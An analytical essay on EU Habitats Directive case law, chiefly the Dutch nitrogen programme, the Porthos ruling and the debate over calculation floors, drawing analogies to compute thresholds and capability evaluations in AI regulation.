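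Yet conservation objectives are political choices too. The two nature directives protect around 2,000 of Europe's hundreds of thousands of species, according to *Article 6 of the Habitats Directive* (Sundseth and Roth, 2014). Governments chose these species because they needed protection, and left the rest of nature largely to other laws. Möckel (2017) notes in *The European ecological network "Natura 2000" and the appropriate assessment* that the great majority of protected sites lie in landscapes that people have shaped by using them, so there is often no untouched state to go back to. The law therefore sets a baseline by convention. According to the European Commission's summary, a site may not fall below its condition at designation, and if it has since improved, the better condition becomes the new minimum.

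Many sites are also already in poor condition. Möckel reports that only 16 percent of habitat types had a favourable status between 2007 and 2012. Authorities must still prevent further damage and allow for recovery. By analogy, an AI developer could not defend a model by pointing out that hospital computers were already easy to attack.

This reply answers much of the objection. A legislature can name a few things that most people want to keep, record their present condition and leave everything else free to change, without deciding what a healthy society looks like. Online banking would fail the test only if lawmakers had listed the security of banks and allowed no change to it.

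Choosing the baseline date is harder. In the bog case, the Commission wants Ireland to restore what the sites have lost since June 1995, when Ireland should have proposed them for protection. The Commission's fallback is the date on which Ireland actually proposed each site. If an AI law used its adoption date as the baseline, it would accept whatever earlier models had already made easier. An earlier date would require somebody to rebuild barriers that may be gone for good.

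Governments are also slow to write objectives down, even for habitats and species. In June 2023 the Court found that Ireland had set no detailed objectives for 140 of 423 sites, according to Agence Europe's *Ireland found to have breached Habitats Directive* (2023). The Government of Ireland's *Judgement issued by CJEU on case C-444/21 EU Commission v Ireland* says that all 423 now have them and that fewer than half of the sites across Europe do. An AI regulator that delayed in this way would end up writing its objectives while a finished model awaited approval, and would be under pressure to choose ones the model could meet. The courts could not easily correct this afterwards. In the Galway case the judges could work out the objective from the reason for listing the site, but a statute that protected only "safety" would not give them enough detail to do the same.

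## The Dutch nitrogen programme and cumulative effects

The Galway ruling kept small losses from adding up by treating every lasting loss of a priority habitat as harm. Authorities can apply that rule to limestone pavement because few projects destroy it. The rule is harder to apply to nitrogen, because nearly every farm, road and building site in the Netherlands deposits some on protected land, and most of that land already receives too much.

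*Opinion of Advocate General Kokott* (2018) reports that 118 of the 162 Dutch Natura 2000 sites are overloaded with nitrogen. *The Nitrogen Approach Program/PAS*, a set of slides by Uylenburg, one of the Dutch judges in the case, puts Dutch nitrogen emissions at about four times the EU average and attributes 61 percent of them to agriculture. An authority can hardly ever be sure that a new cowshed will do no harm to an overloaded site, but refusing the cowshed does little for the site. The Dutch government tried to escape this deadlock by assessing everything at once.

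### How the programme worked

The Programmatic Approach to Nitrogen, usually called the PAS after its Dutch initials, took effect on 1 July 2015 and was to run for six years. It aimed to preserve and, where necessary, restore nitrogen-sensitive habitats, and also to make room for new activities that emit nitrogen. The government thought it could do both because it expected nitrogen deposition to fall.

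Part of the expected fall would come from trends and policies outside the programme, which Dutch lawyers call autonomous developments. The rest would come from new measures at the source. The government set emission limits for livestock sheds, planned tighter rules on spreading manure, and agreed changes to feed and farm management with the farmers' organisations. Officials calculated that these measures would cut ammonia emissions by 13.4 kilotonnes a year by 2020 but, to be safe, counted on only 6.4. Site managers would also do restoration work, such as removing birch saplings, cutting sods and damming ditches to raise the water table. This work helps the vegetation withstand nitrogen but does not reduce it.

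The government then had an appropriate assessment made for the whole programme, with a separate analysis of each site. The assessors started from the deposition in 2014, added what new activities might deposit over six years, allowed for the expected cuts and the restoration work, and concluded that no site would be harmed. The deposition they had cleared for new activities at each site became its "room for deposition". This room included half of the reduction expected from new measures to cut emissions at source. The Raad van State's *Uitspraak 201600614/3/R2* (2019) describes a diagram in the programme that shows the reduction as liquid in a tube, with half of it poured back.

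From then on, developers did not need individual nitrogen assessments. The official software, AERIUS, calculated how much nitrogen a project would deposit on each hectare of sensitive habitat, and the result determined what the developer had to do.

| Deposition from the project (mol per hectare per year) | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 | None |
| Between 0.05 and 1 | No permit, but in some cases a notification |
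| Above 1 | A permit, with room for deposition allocated to any increase |

The lower threshold corresponds to 0.7 grams of nitrogen per hectare per year. Main roads more than 3 kilometres from a site and main waterways more than 5 kilometres away were also exempt.

The assessors had reserved part of the room for exempt contributions. If 5 percent or less of that reserve was left on any hectare of a site, the upper limit for exempt contributions to the site fell from 1 mol to 0.05. Provinces could allocate at most 60 percent of the room for livestock farms in the first three years, but roads and industry could use theirs at once, as Uylenburg explains. Officials would monitor deposition every year, and the government could add measures or reduce the room if the results were poor.

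The Dutch nitrogen programme was a serious attempt to deal with cumulative effects, because the authorities kept a running account of the room for additional nitrogen deposition in a shared register. Its weakness was that the provinces could give out this room before deposition had fallen.

### Six farms near the Peel

In December 2015 the province of North Brabant used the programme to grant permits to six livestock farms that deposited nitrogen on the Groote Peel and the Deurnsche Peel & Mariapeel, two protected areas with raised bog. The largest increase, up to 2.99 mol (about 42 grams) per hectare per year, would come from a new farm with 300 dairy cows and 320 pigs. A pig farm would add 0.27 mol. The province granted a poultry farm with 50,000 birds its permit on the ground that it added nothing, because the programme's assessors had already counted its emissions as background. A local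 conservation group, Werkgroep Behoud de Peel, challenged all six permits.

In a parallel case, two other associations objected to rules in Gelderland and Limburg that exempted grazing and manure spreading from permits. These exemptions also relied on the programme's assessment.

When the Raad van State referred both cases to the Court of Justice in May 2017, it thought the programme might be compatible with the Directive. It saw no real difference between assessing many projects together and assessing them separately, and the programme had led to many useful measures. Kokott also welcomed the idea of an overall plan, but saw "room for improvement in its practical implementation".

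### The Court's answers

In its judgment of 7 November 2018, the Court first held that grazing cattle and spreading manure near a protected site can be projects, even if they are not physical interventions in the natural surroundings. This brought everyday farming within Article 6(3).

A recurring activity that began before the Directive applied, such as manure spreading, can count as a single continuing project and need no new approval if it has a common purpose and continues in the same place and under the same conditions. Landmark Chambers' *CJEU gives judgment in habitats nitrogen deposition case* reproduces the court's answer in English. A farmer who moved to other fields or changed technique might therefore need an assessment. An assessment could be needed even though manure spreading as a whole deposited no more nitrogen than before, because deposition could still have increased on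 a particular site.

The Court accepted that authorities may grant permits under the programme on the basis of an earlier assessment of a total amount of deposition. It saw an advantage in such an assessment, which makes it possible to "examine better the cumulative effects of various projects". But national judges must first examine the science thoroughly and satisfy themselves that there is no reasonable doubt that each project is harmless, the same standard that applies when a project is assessed on its own.

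The Court set the same condition for the thresholds. A state may let small contributions through without individual permission if the earlier assessment has ruled out harm from them. Whether 0.05 mol can be treated as harmless therefore depends on the quality of that assessment. The Raad van State later relied on this case law when it struck down an exemption for construction work, as Bird & Bird's *The impact of annulling the partial nitrogen construction exemption* explains.

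The Court applied the usual screening threshold to the blanket exemptions in Gelderland and Limburg, so they were lawful only if grazing and manure spreading were certain to have no significant effect.

The Court's answer on benefits was the most obviously damaging to the programme. Assessors may not count the expected benefits of a measure unless those benefits are certain at the time of the assessment. This applies to conservation work, to measures taken specially for the programme and to declines in nitrogen deposition that have nothing to do with it. The Court said that benefits are often uncertain because nobody has yet worked out how to bring them about, or because scientists cannot yet quantify them with certainty. The Dutch plan to monitor the results and adjust the measures did not solve the problem, just as monitoring had not saved the approval at Moorburg.

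The Court added that an authority cannot justify approving a harmful project by citing the benefits of measures that Article 6(1) and (2) already require the state to take.

Only the final answer was much help to the provinces. It concerned existing farms and the continuing duty to prevent deterioration, for which the Court accepted monitoring and the power to impose penalties, up to and including closing a farm.

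### The origin of additionality

The parties disagreed about what the judgment meant. North Brabant argued that any benefit counted as long as it was certain. The Peel group thought that the two short paragraphs separately prohibited using a measure that the site needs anyway as *wisselgeld*, or small change, to offset new emissions. On 29 May 2019 the Raad van State sided with the group on this point and gave up its earlier view.

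This is the origin of additionality in Dutch nitrogen law. If a habitat needs a nitrogen reduction to keep it from deteriorating, an authority cannot use any of that reduction for permits. Once the habitat's preservation is secure, the authority may use a further measure to offset a project, provided that the decision on the project or programme itself requires the measure. If the habitat also has to recover, the authority must be sure that it can still recover without that measure.

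The Court had said only that the benefits of autonomous developments must be certain, so the Dutch judges had to work out largely for themselves how to treat such developments. The Raad van State reasoned that, under Article 6, only protective measures can offset a project's harm. A general decline in deposition, however certain, can therefore only help to show the site's condition. This reading seems sensible, because if a farmer could claim credit for cleaner cars, so could every other applicant, and the same decline would soon be counted several times.

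Years before the ruling, while the programme was before parliament, the government said that nobody could tell for each measure whether it served to conserve the sites or to offset new emissions. It considered this irrelevant because the package as a whole did both. The ruling made the distinction central, because a nitrogen reduction that the bog needs cannot also be used to offset a farmer's new emissions.

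How much of the expected cut in deposition a habitat needs depends on its condition. The judges declined the Peel group's request to treat the critical load as an absolute limit, but they did regard the size and duration of any excess as important indicators. According to the programme's own analysis, deposition in the Peel would still exceed the critical load of several habitat types after 2030, and without further measures the bog would shrink and deteriorate. On those facts, it is hard to see how any of the expected cut could have been spare.

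Additionality has a weakness, because the Directive lets states choose the method and pace of restoration. A government could use this year's reduction for permits and argue that later measures would still make recovery possible. The rule's strictness in practice therefore depends on how much proof judges demand that those measures will be taken. According to Stibbe's *Netherlands further locked in*, the Raad van State has since extended additionality to activities that already have a permit.

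The programme also failed because its benefits were not certain enough. Some restoration work had not begun when the assessors counted its benefits, and some of the source measures were not yet in force. No one could say with enough certainty how much each hectare would benefit. The Peel group pointed out that the emission limits for sheds would take effect only as farmers built new sheds. It also cited the government's interim evaluation of August 2018, which showed that ammonia emissions had risen slightly since 2013. The safety margin of 7 kilotonnes did not solve the problem, because the figure that remained after subtracting it was still uncertain.

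Thirteen days before the last hearing, North Brabant tried to fill one gap by submitting a memo from RIVM, the national institute for public health and the environment. In it, RIVM examined how much the sum of contributions below 0.05 mol changes with the location of their sources, which an authority needs to know before it can exempt such contributions. The judges disregarded the memo because the Peel group did not have time to respond to such a technical document.

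Uylenburg gives a stricter and more practical account of certainty than the Court did. As a rule, a measure must already be in place by the time of the assessment. Its benefits must either have appeared already or be scientifically quantifiable with certainty, and they must arrive before the project does any damage. Technical equipment that forms part of the project, such as an air scrubber on a new shed, need not be in place yet.

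### Why a falling total was not enough

Suppose that a bog has a critical load of 1,000 mol of nitrogen per hectare per year and receives 1,400. The government forecasts a cut of 100 over six years and uses half of it to permit farms that will add 50. The forecast total is 1,350, so the bog would receive less nitrogen than it does now, even with the new farms.

| Situation | Deposition on the bog |
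|---|---|
| Before the programme | 1,400 |
| The farms start before the cut arrives | 1,450 |
| The farms start and the cut turns out to be only 40 | 1,410 |
| The cut succeeds and the farms start | 1,350 |
| The cut succeeds and the province grants no permits | 1,300 |

The second and third rows show the problem with granting permits before the cut in nitrogen is certain. If the province grants the permits on the first day, the bog may receive more nitrogen for several years. If the cut is smaller than expected, deposition never falls below its old level, and the farms will be hard to close.

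Even if the government waited until the cut had fully succeeded, the ruling would still forbid the permits. A bog that receives 40 percent more than its critical load, with no foreseeable end to the excess, needs the whole cut just to stop deteriorating, and the state was already obliged to make that cut. The farms' effect should therefore be measured from 1,300 rather than 1,400, and from that baseline they add 50. The government is right that the total falls, but it credits the farms with a reduction that they did not cause and that should have happened without them.

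If nitrogen deposition on the bog falls by 100 mol every six years, it reaches the critical load after 24 years. If the government allocates half of each cut to new farms, this takes 48 years, and plants that might have survived 24 years of excess nitrogen may not survive 48.

A national or even a local average can also hide a rise in nitrogen deposition at a particular site. Suppose the cut of 100 mol is an average over two hectares, with deposition falling by 160 on one and 40 on the other. If the new farms are next to the second hectare and add 50 there, its deposition ends up 10 mol higher than before, although the average has still fallen.

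The same farms could get permits in other ways. If they fitted equipment that kept the extra 50 mol in the sheds, there would be nothing to offset. The government could also secure the bog's preservation and recovery with one set of measures, then add a second set, solely for these permits, that removed a further 50 mol from the same hectares. That would probably satisfy the Raad van State, though the second set would have to be working before the cows arrived.

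A defender of the programme could object that this example assumes the cut would have happened anyway. The farmers' organisations had signed an agreement on feed and management, presumably partly in return for room to grow. Uylenburg puts the difference the programme makes at 50 mol per hectare per year in 2020 and 75 in 2030. If the alternative was no programme at all, the bog is better off at 1,350 with the programme than at 1,400 without it.

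The legal reply is that doing nothing was never a lawful alternative, because Article 6 obliges the state to prevent deterioration whether or not farmers get something in return. This is convincing in law but less so politically, because a government that cannot offer permits in exchange for reductions has to use money or compulsion, and may then achieve smaller reductions. The ruling does not remove that risk, but it does prevent a government from using its own failure to protect a site as the baseline for approving further harm.

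### What came to a halt

The Raad van State ruled that the programme's assessment was inadequate, so authorities could no longer rely on it to grant permits. North Brabant had to decide on the six farms again. The thresholds and distance limits also became invalid, because they were based on the same assessment.

The ruling's effects went far beyond farming. Two weeks later, the Minister of Agriculture, Nature and Food Quality told parliament in *Voortgang Natura 2000* (2019) that it had immediate and severe consequences for individual businesses and also affected plans for flood protection, infrastructure, housing and climate policy. The number of construction projects affected is often put at about 18,000, which is best read as a rough estimate, not a count of refused permits. There is a firmer figure for exempted activities. According to Stibbe's *The impact of the Division's PAN decision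 on the permissibility of nitrogen*, more than 3,300 of them had been registered with the authorities under the programme and now needed permission after all, although their owners had followed the rules in force at the time. Permits that could no longer be appealed remained valid, at least for the time being.

Stibbe points out that not all projects were blocked. New projects could still be possible where deposition on a hectare was below the critical load, and a project with a strong enough public interest could seek approval under the override. But an ordinary farm or housing estate near an overloaded site now needed its own assessment, which had to rule out harm from a few grams of nitrogen without relying on the national forecast.

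The question also arises outside the Netherlands. Kokott cites a European Environment Agency estimate that 73 percent of all Natura 2000 sites were overloaded with nitrogen in 2010. An Irish court has since asked the Court of Justice about permission to spread more manure than EU law normally allows, and Kokott (2026) advised on that case in March in *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott*.

### Four rules for programmes of small contributions

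The two rulings allow a state to approve many small contributions through a single programme. They also imply four rules for whoever runs it.

1. **Count every contribution.** The total has to include what the site already receives, what the programme permits and what it exempts. Projects that authorities have approved elsewhere count too. Two weeks before the Dutch ruling, the Federal Administrative Court's *Press release no. 38/2019* (2019) announced a similar German decision in a case involving nitrogen: as a rule, assessors must include every project that already has approval, even if its developer applied later than the one under review. The total must then be safe at each place, beyond reasonable scientific doubt.

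2. **Count only certain benefits.** A forecast, a target or a promise to adjust the measures later cannot support a permit. If officials can defend only part of an expected reduction on the day of the assessment, they may use only that part.

3. **Use only additional reductions.** The site has first claim on any reduction that it needs for its preservation or recovery. A general decline does not create room for permits either. An authority can offset new contributions only with measures that it imposes for that purpose, over and above what the site needs.

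4. **Reduce first, and in the right place.** The reduction must take effect before the contribution it is meant to offset, and on the same hectares. An administrator who wants to permit 50 mol in the spring needs to have removed 50 additional mol there by then.

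## Porthos and contributions too small to measure

After the 2019 ruling on the nitrogen programme, temporary exhaust from an excavator near a heath overloaded with nitrogen could delay a housing estate. From 1 July 2021, the Dutch legislature let authorities ignore nitrogen from construction when they decided whether a project needed a nature permit, to spare builders the individual assessments that the ruling required.

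De Brauw's *Landmark ruling* (2022), a note by a Dutch law firm, explains the reasoning. Construction is temporary and moves from site to site, so no single place receives a lasting load of nitrogen. Its emissions merge into the national background, which the government was already reducing by other means. The trouble with this argument is that a heath beside a growing town may receive nitrogen from one temporary site after another for decades.

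### The Porthos ruling

A court struck down the exemption in a case about Porthos, a climate project to pipe carbon dioxide from industry in the port of Rotterdam to empty gas fields under the North Sea. The project could store a tenth of that industry's emissions each year, according to Mondaq's *Dutch Council Of State Grants The ‘Go Ahead' For The Porthos* (2023). The government relied on the exemption and did not assess the nitrogen from building the pipeline and compressor station. The environmental group Mobilisation for the Environment challenged this in court.

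On 2 November 2022 the Raad van State struck down the exemption because a blanket rule for all construction violated the Directive's precautionary principle. The government had also not yet carried out some of its reduction measures, and the benefits of the others were uncertain. The nitrogen programme had failed for the same reason.

Porthos now needed a study of its own. The construction work would deposit between 0.01 and 0.57 mol of nitrogen per hectare per year (at most 8 grams) on parts of the surrounding sites, and only while the work lasted. The environmental group argued that the study underestimated the effects. On 16 August 2023 the Raad van State ruled that objective data excluded a significant effect on any of the sites. The project therefore passed at screening and needed no nature permit.

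Porthos passed because of the evidence about these particular habitats. Its climate benefits were not the reason, since public interest counts only under the override. In *Reflectie over de (juridische) noodzaak van flankerend beleid* (2026), Chris Backes, an environmental lawyer, and Arthur Petersen, a specialist in the use of scientific models, cite Porthos for the rule behind the decision, which presumes that any extra deposition on an overloaded site may do harm unless research shows otherwise. Porthos had done that research, as had the builders of an offshore electricity grid and the planners of a seaport in two earlier cases that De Brauw describes.

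The judges stressed that they were not setting a threshold. Another project depositing the same 0.57 mol of nitrogen would need its own study, because the nitrogen might fall on a more sensitive habitat.

### How the model rounds to zero

AERIUS, the official model, already had a threshold of a kind, the calculation floor. It rounds its results to a hundredth of a mol, so it records anything below 0.005 mol per hectare per year as zero.

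Suppose that 200 boilers, barns and roads each deposit 0.004 mol on the same hectare. AERIUS records each deposit as zero, but the hectare receives 0.8 mol, or 11 grams. This does not matter much in practice, because it would take 250,000 such sources to reach a critical load of 1,000 mol. But if the floor were 0.5 mol and each of the 200 sources deposited 0.4, the hectare would receive 80 mol, or 8 percent of the critical load, and the official total would still be zero. In general, *n* sources below a floor *f* can add up to almost *n* × *f*, and the floor does not limit *n*.

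In 2020, an advisory committee on nitrogen modelling chaired by Leen Hordijk considered a result as small as 0.005 mol to be false precision, because the model's uncertainty is far larger. But it also thought permits needed such a low threshold to stop many small emissions from adding up to a large increase.

### Petersen's argument for a higher floor

Farmers, builders and many politicians wanted a higher floor, and in 2024 Petersen made a scientific argument for one. Petersen argues that the model is not fit to assess depositions below 1 mol per hectare per year, because nobody can distinguish them from zero with enough certainty or tie them to a particular source. If so, an authority that refuses a permit because of a calculated 0.3 mol is relying on a causal link that science cannot establish.

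Studies put the smallest deposition that instruments can reliably detect at around 10 mol. Petersen sets the floor ten times lower, so that it will remain safe for many years as instruments improve. Petersen also points to other countries, such as Germany, which applies the same Directive with a floor of 21 mol.

In *Update expertoordeel*, Petersen (2024) separately argues that a small chance multiplied by a small effect gives a negligible risk. Unlike the main argument, which is about knowledge, this is a claim about harm.

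Other scientists were more cautious. In August 2024, researchers at TNO, a Dutch applied research institute, and the University of Amsterdam reported that atmospheric science gave no basis for any specific floor (TNO 2024). They considered it plausible that a floor exists, but the weaknesses they found in the model can add an uncertainty of a factor of two to three to any result, small or large. This may weaken Petersen's argument, because if doubt about the source disqualifies a result of 0.4 mol, it might also disqualify one of 4 mol.

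### The advice of May 2025

In March 2025 the agriculture minister asked the advisory division of the Raad van State whether the government could introduce a floor of 1 mol. The division is separate from the Raad van State's judges, and its advice does not bind them. It replied on 23 May that the proposal was legally vulnerable (Raad van State, 2025).

Its main point was that a deposition too small to measure still exists and that a model can still estimate it. Doubling a source's emissions doubles its deposition at a given spot, whether the source is small or large, and the relative uncertainty is about the same for both. If an authority ignores small contributions, it will always underestimate the total. A floor based on what instruments can detect would also have to change whenever they improved.

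The advice distinguishes a calculation floor, which is supposed to follow from science, from a threshold the government chooses as policy. The advisers thought judges might well treat 1 mol as a policy threshold. The floor would then have to meet the same conditions as the nitrogen programme's thresholds, starting with an appropriate assessment of the total it exempts.

Supporters of the floor had a good precedent. Since 2022 AERIUS has ignored deposition more than 25 kilometres from its source, and in April 2023 the judges in the ViA15 motorway case accepted this cut-off as the best scientific knowledge. The advisers replied that the uncertainties at long distances are of a different kind and that scientists did not fully agree on Petersen's floor. They considered a floor defensible only once the government had put an effective nature restoration package in place.

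### The builders' reply

The Economic Institute for Construction (EIB) responded in July 2025 with *De casus voor een ondergrens van 1 mol/ha/jaar voor stikstofdeposities* (van Hoek, Koeckhoven and colleagues, 2025). The report estimated that nitrogen rules blocked 9 percent of planned new homes and that another 13 percent needed a nature permit. A floor of 1 mol per hectare per year would reduce these shares to 3 and 1 percent. Between 2025 and 2030, about 23,000 more homes could go ahead and 55,000 would no longer need a permit.

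They also disputed the law, arguing that the Directive concerns significant effects and that in statistics an estimate is not significant if nobody can reliably distinguish it from zero. They thought the advisers were demanding a certainty that the existing floor does not provide either, and were treating one institute's reservation as a lack of consensus. They cited Article 2(3) of the Directive, under which measures must take account of economic, social and cultural requirements.

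The appeal to statistics is the weakest of these arguments. An effect is statistically insignificant when the data cannot show that it exists, but Article 6(3) requires the authority to show that harm will not occur. The comparison with Germany is stronger. According to the EIB, Germany's highest administrative court recently reaffirmed the 21 mol floor, for reasons the Dutch advisers reject. Only the Court of Justice could settle which country reads the Directive correctly.

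To assess cumulative effects, the EIB had looked at every housing project that the new floor would exempt around two large protected areas, the Veluwe and the Rijntakken. The highest combined deposition was 2.5 mol, about 0.2 percent of what the area already receives. This is useful evidence that new homes alone would add little. But 2.5 mol is two and a half times the proposed floor, so a single project that deposited as much would need an assessment. The main concern is livestock farms. Backes and Petersen cite a study for the Dutch provinces that expected these farms to produce most of the extra emissions, since they could expand once nitrogen no longer limited them.

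### Two ways a court could reason

By January 2026 the proposal had changed slightly, so that AERIUS would round to whole mols and any result below 0.5 would become zero. Backes and Petersen examined how judges might respond if scientists broadly agreed that the model cannot tie smaller results to a source. They concluded that even this agreement would not settle the legal question, which is notable given Petersen's co-authorship.

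Judges could reason that the law cannot count an effect that science cannot attribute to a particular project. There would then be no figures to add up, and the state would have to deal with any cumulative increase under its continuing duties to conserve and restore the sites. The judges seem to have reasoned roughly this way when they accepted the 25-kilometre limit. The government had promised extra emission cuts at the time, but the ruling does not mention the promise, so nobody knows whether it helped persuade them.

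Judges could instead start from the duty to exclude harm. Nobody can rule out that a project below 0.5 mol deposits some nitrogen, and many such projects together may well deposit a meaningful amount. Raising the floor would then make AERIUS worse for the assessment that Article 6(3) requires. As Backes and Petersen put it, a judge asks which method best excludes harm to the site, not which best links an emission to a deposition.

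They cannot predict which view the judges will take, so they recommend that the government tie the floor to measures that rule out any local increase. According to the study for the provinces, average deposition would hardly change but would rise meaningfully in some places, so the measures would have to work in those places. They could include gradually falling emission ceilings for livestock farms, or extra cuts at least as large as the expected increase. The cuts would have to be certain before the increase could occur, and the government would have to repeat them, because new projects would keep using the floor.

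Parliamentarians were less doubtful. On 16 June, Boomsma and five co-signatories proposed in *Motie van het lid Boomsma c.s* (2026) that the government introduce a floor of at least 0.5 mol by 1 July 2027. According to the motion, measures can effectively mitigate any small cumulative effects, so these effects cannot be a legal obstacle.

The state advocate (Landsadvocaat), the government's outside lawyer, wrote a more careful note on the same day. According to that note, *Rekenkundige ondergrens stikstofberekeningen* (2026), judges will examine as a question of fact whether a floor represents the best scientific knowledge, perhaps with their own experts, so a minister cannot settle it by announcement.

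The note also considers netting. Suppose a new barn would deposit 0.8 mol and its owner buys out two neighbours who deposit 0.4 mol each. If AERIUS rounds only the final difference, the result is zero. But if nobody can attribute 0.4 mol to a source, the barn should get no credit for the neighbours' reductions, because they count as zero too. The state advocate leaves this problem to the scientists.

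The year before, the government had planned to test the floor in a single court case before applying it everywhere. The Landsadvocaat's *Rekenkundige ondergrens stikstofdepositie* (2025) considered this unusual but justified, because if the floor failed in court, every project built under it would turn out to have been illegal. The same thing had already happened to activities registered under the nitrogen programme.

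No court seems to have ruled on the higher floor yet. On 3 November 2026 the government set 1 July 2027 as the date for introducing it, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet legt stikstofaanpak vast en zet steun voor boeren klaar* (2026). Before then, the government must finalise its nitrogen targets and measures, the rules for zones around vulnerable sites, and specific measures to prevent regional increases. This is close to what Backes and Petersen recommended. The farming paper Nieuwe Oogst calls these hard conditions in *Kabinet stelt drie voorwaarden voor invoering rekenkundige ondergrens* (2026), so the date may slip.

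### Unmeasurable is not the same as harmless

Much of the dispute comes from confusing the claim that an effect is harmless with the claim that nobody can measure it. Porthos passed the test on the ground that its effect was harmless, whereas Petersen's main argument for the floor supports only the claim that an effect can't be measured.

An effect that nobody can measure may still be harmless, and most depositions below 0.5 mol probably are, taken alone. Average deposition in the Netherlands was about 1,410 mol per hectare in 2024, according to Compendium voor de Leefomgeving's *Stikstofdepositie, 1990-2025* (2026), so 0.5 mol is less than 0.05% of it. But this argument from size needs ecological support, and it doesn't account for how many such contributions there will be.

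We can also know a total without knowing its parts. Suppose the estimate for each of the same 200 sources of 0.4 mol has a standard error of 0.4 mol, so that none is distinguishable from zero. If the errors are independent, the total of 80 mol has a standard error of 0.4 × √200, or about 6 mol, and is clearly distinguishable from zero. The errors may not be independent, because a flaw in the model could distort every estimate in the same direction. But even if every estimate were three times too high, the hectare would still receive about 27 mol.

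Petersen could reply that such a sum has no scientific standing because nobody has validated the model at this level. That may justify not blaming an individual farmer for 0.4 mol, but it is a poor reason to count the deposition from all 200 sources as zero, since the nitrogen lands somewhere, as Petersen's opinion accepts.

### Compute thresholds as exemptions

AI laws often use training compute to decide which models need close attention. The EU's AI Act of 2024, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. If a no-adverse-effect test applied only above such a threshold, every model below it would be exempt.

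In Dutch terms, this line would be a policy threshold, not a calculation floor. Developers can estimate their training compute fairly well, and nobody argues that the effects of smaller models are inherently too faint to detect. The legislature assumes that these models are harmless enough. Under the nitrogen rulings, it could assume this only after someone had assessed the combined effect of all the exempt models.

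The assumption would also become less reliable every year. A mol of nitrogen always has the same fertilising effect, but AI developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same compute. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability each year, then after three years a model trained just below the threshold could do what would have taken eight times as much compute when the legislature set it. Developers would also have a reason to stay just below the threshold, as farmers would have a reason to plan barns that deposit 0.49 mol.

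The risk also grows with the number of exempt models. Suppose 200 of them could help with a certain attack, and each has a 1 percent chance of a flaw in its safeguards that lets an attacker get this help. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one model has such a flaw is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. An attacker needs only one flawed model, so a regulator that assessed each model alone would find a risk of 1 percent and miss most of the combined risk.

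However, the help that models give attackers does not add up as neatly as nitrogen. Each further kilogram of nitrogen harms a bog, but once one model gives an attacker everything needed, a second adds very little. The regulator would therefore have to study the exempt models as a group to find out what a determined user could do with the best of them, or with several together.

Even so, not every small model needs a full assessment. Students, hospitals and small firms train many models, and a regulator that examined each one would have little time left for the dangerous ones. The EIB's figures on housing show how damaging a strict rule can be when most of the projects it catches are probably harmless.

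Porthos suggests a sensible way to handle a model that is above the compute line but unlikely to be dangerous, such as one trained only to forecast the weather. Its developer could submit a short study showing that the model has none of the relevant abilities, and the regulator could clear it at screening, though the next large model would need its own clearance.

### Increases within the error of a test

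A second kind of exemption can arise without legislation. Developers often compare a new model with its predecessor and may report no significant increase in a dangerous ability. This may mean only that the increase was smaller than the test's margin of error.

Suppose a regulator gives each new model 500 dangerous tasks. The first model solves 20 percent of them, and each later model's true success rate is 2 percentage points higher than the last one's. With 500 tasks, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference between two models is about 5 or 6 points, so most comparisons with the previous model show no significant increase. After ten more releases the success rate has doubled to 40 percent, although the regulator may have recorded nearly every increase as zero.

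Part of the remedy is to compare every model with the same fixed baseline. By the fourth release, the true increase over the first model would be 8 points, which is larger than the margin of error, so it would usually show up.

The burden of proof must also fall on the developer. If an increase counts only when it is statistically significant, as the EIB's reading of the Directive implies, a developer benefits from imprecise tests. With only 50 tasks, the margin of error is about 16 points, so a considerable increase could be treated as no increase. Petersen's floor at least comes from instruments that farmers don't control, whereas an AI developer may design its own test.

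A rule modelled on Article 6(3) would require the developer to show that the increase was below a limit fixed in advance. To get the margin of error down to 1 percentage point in this example, the developer would need about 12,000 tasks per model. The regulator could reduce this work by pooling results from many developers, because here too 200 uncertain results can give a fairly certain total, provided that the tests do not share the same flaw.

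### What an exemption would need

Exempting small contributions shifts responsibility for them from the applicant to the government. *Rekenkundige ondergrens versus drempelwaarde*, a comparison in the Dutch parliamentary papers, notes that this happens with small depositions under both a calculation floor and a policy threshold. An AI developer below the compute line would likewise not have to prove anything, and the state would have to deal with the combined effects of the exempt models.

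A regulator can account for small contributions only if it knows they exist. The Dutch plan is weak here because nobody has to report an activity that falls below the floor, and the government cannot monitor the floor's effect separately from everything else. An AI law could exempt small models from assessment but still require developers to register them. Registration would take a few minutes.

The state could then limit the combined effect of the exempt models. Each year the regulator would measure how far these models had together weakened a protected barrier, such as the difficulty of making a pathogen. As the effect approached the limit, the regulator would lower the compute line. The nitrogen programme had a similar mechanism, and its weakness was how officials calculated the total they could exempt. An AI regulator would need to act earlier than the Dutch authorities did, because it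 cannot recall a model whose files are already public.

The other possibility is to offset the total risk from exempt models by reducing risk elsewhere. If exempt models made it slightly easier to design a pathogen, the state could require every company that makes DNA to order to screen its customers and their orders. The screening would have to work before the exemption took effect. It would also have to reduce the same risk, since better back-up systems in hospitals would not stop anyone from making a pathogen. The state would have to keep strengthening the screening as new exempt models appeared.

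It is less clear whether additionality would apply. Backes and Petersen think it does not apply to the measures accompanying the Dutch floor, because these only make a method of assessment safe to use and do not offset a particular project. A judge who followed the stricter line might disagree, since the exempted projects could not go ahead without those measures. For AI, the stricter view seems safer. If existing models already make DNA screening necessary, a government that also counts screening in favour of exempt models is counting the same reduction in risk twice.

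## Rendac, Schiphol and whether to judge the change or the whole

A calculation floor lets an authority ignore a contribution because it is small. Until the end of 2024, Dutch authorities could also ignore a large contribution if it replaced one at least as large on the same land. A farmer who wanted a new barn could subtract the old barn's emissions and needed no permit if the result was zero or less. Dutch lawyers call this internal netting. External netting subtracts emissions that stop somewhere else, usually at another business.

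### Subtracting the old barn

The Raad van State confirmed this practice in the Logtsebaan ruling of 20 January 2021. As *Hoe waait de wind in Nederland* (2026) explains, a business could use netting at screening to show that its plans would have no significant effect, so it did not need a permit. If a new barn deposits 3 mol of nitrogen on a bog and closing the old one removes 3 mol, the bog receives the same amount as before.

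Before 2020, a business that netted to zero still needed a permit, which the authority could grant after weighing the interests involved. The authority could also set a policy on how much of the business's unused capacity counted. The legislature abolished this kind of permit from 1 January 2020, and such a business no longer needed permission.

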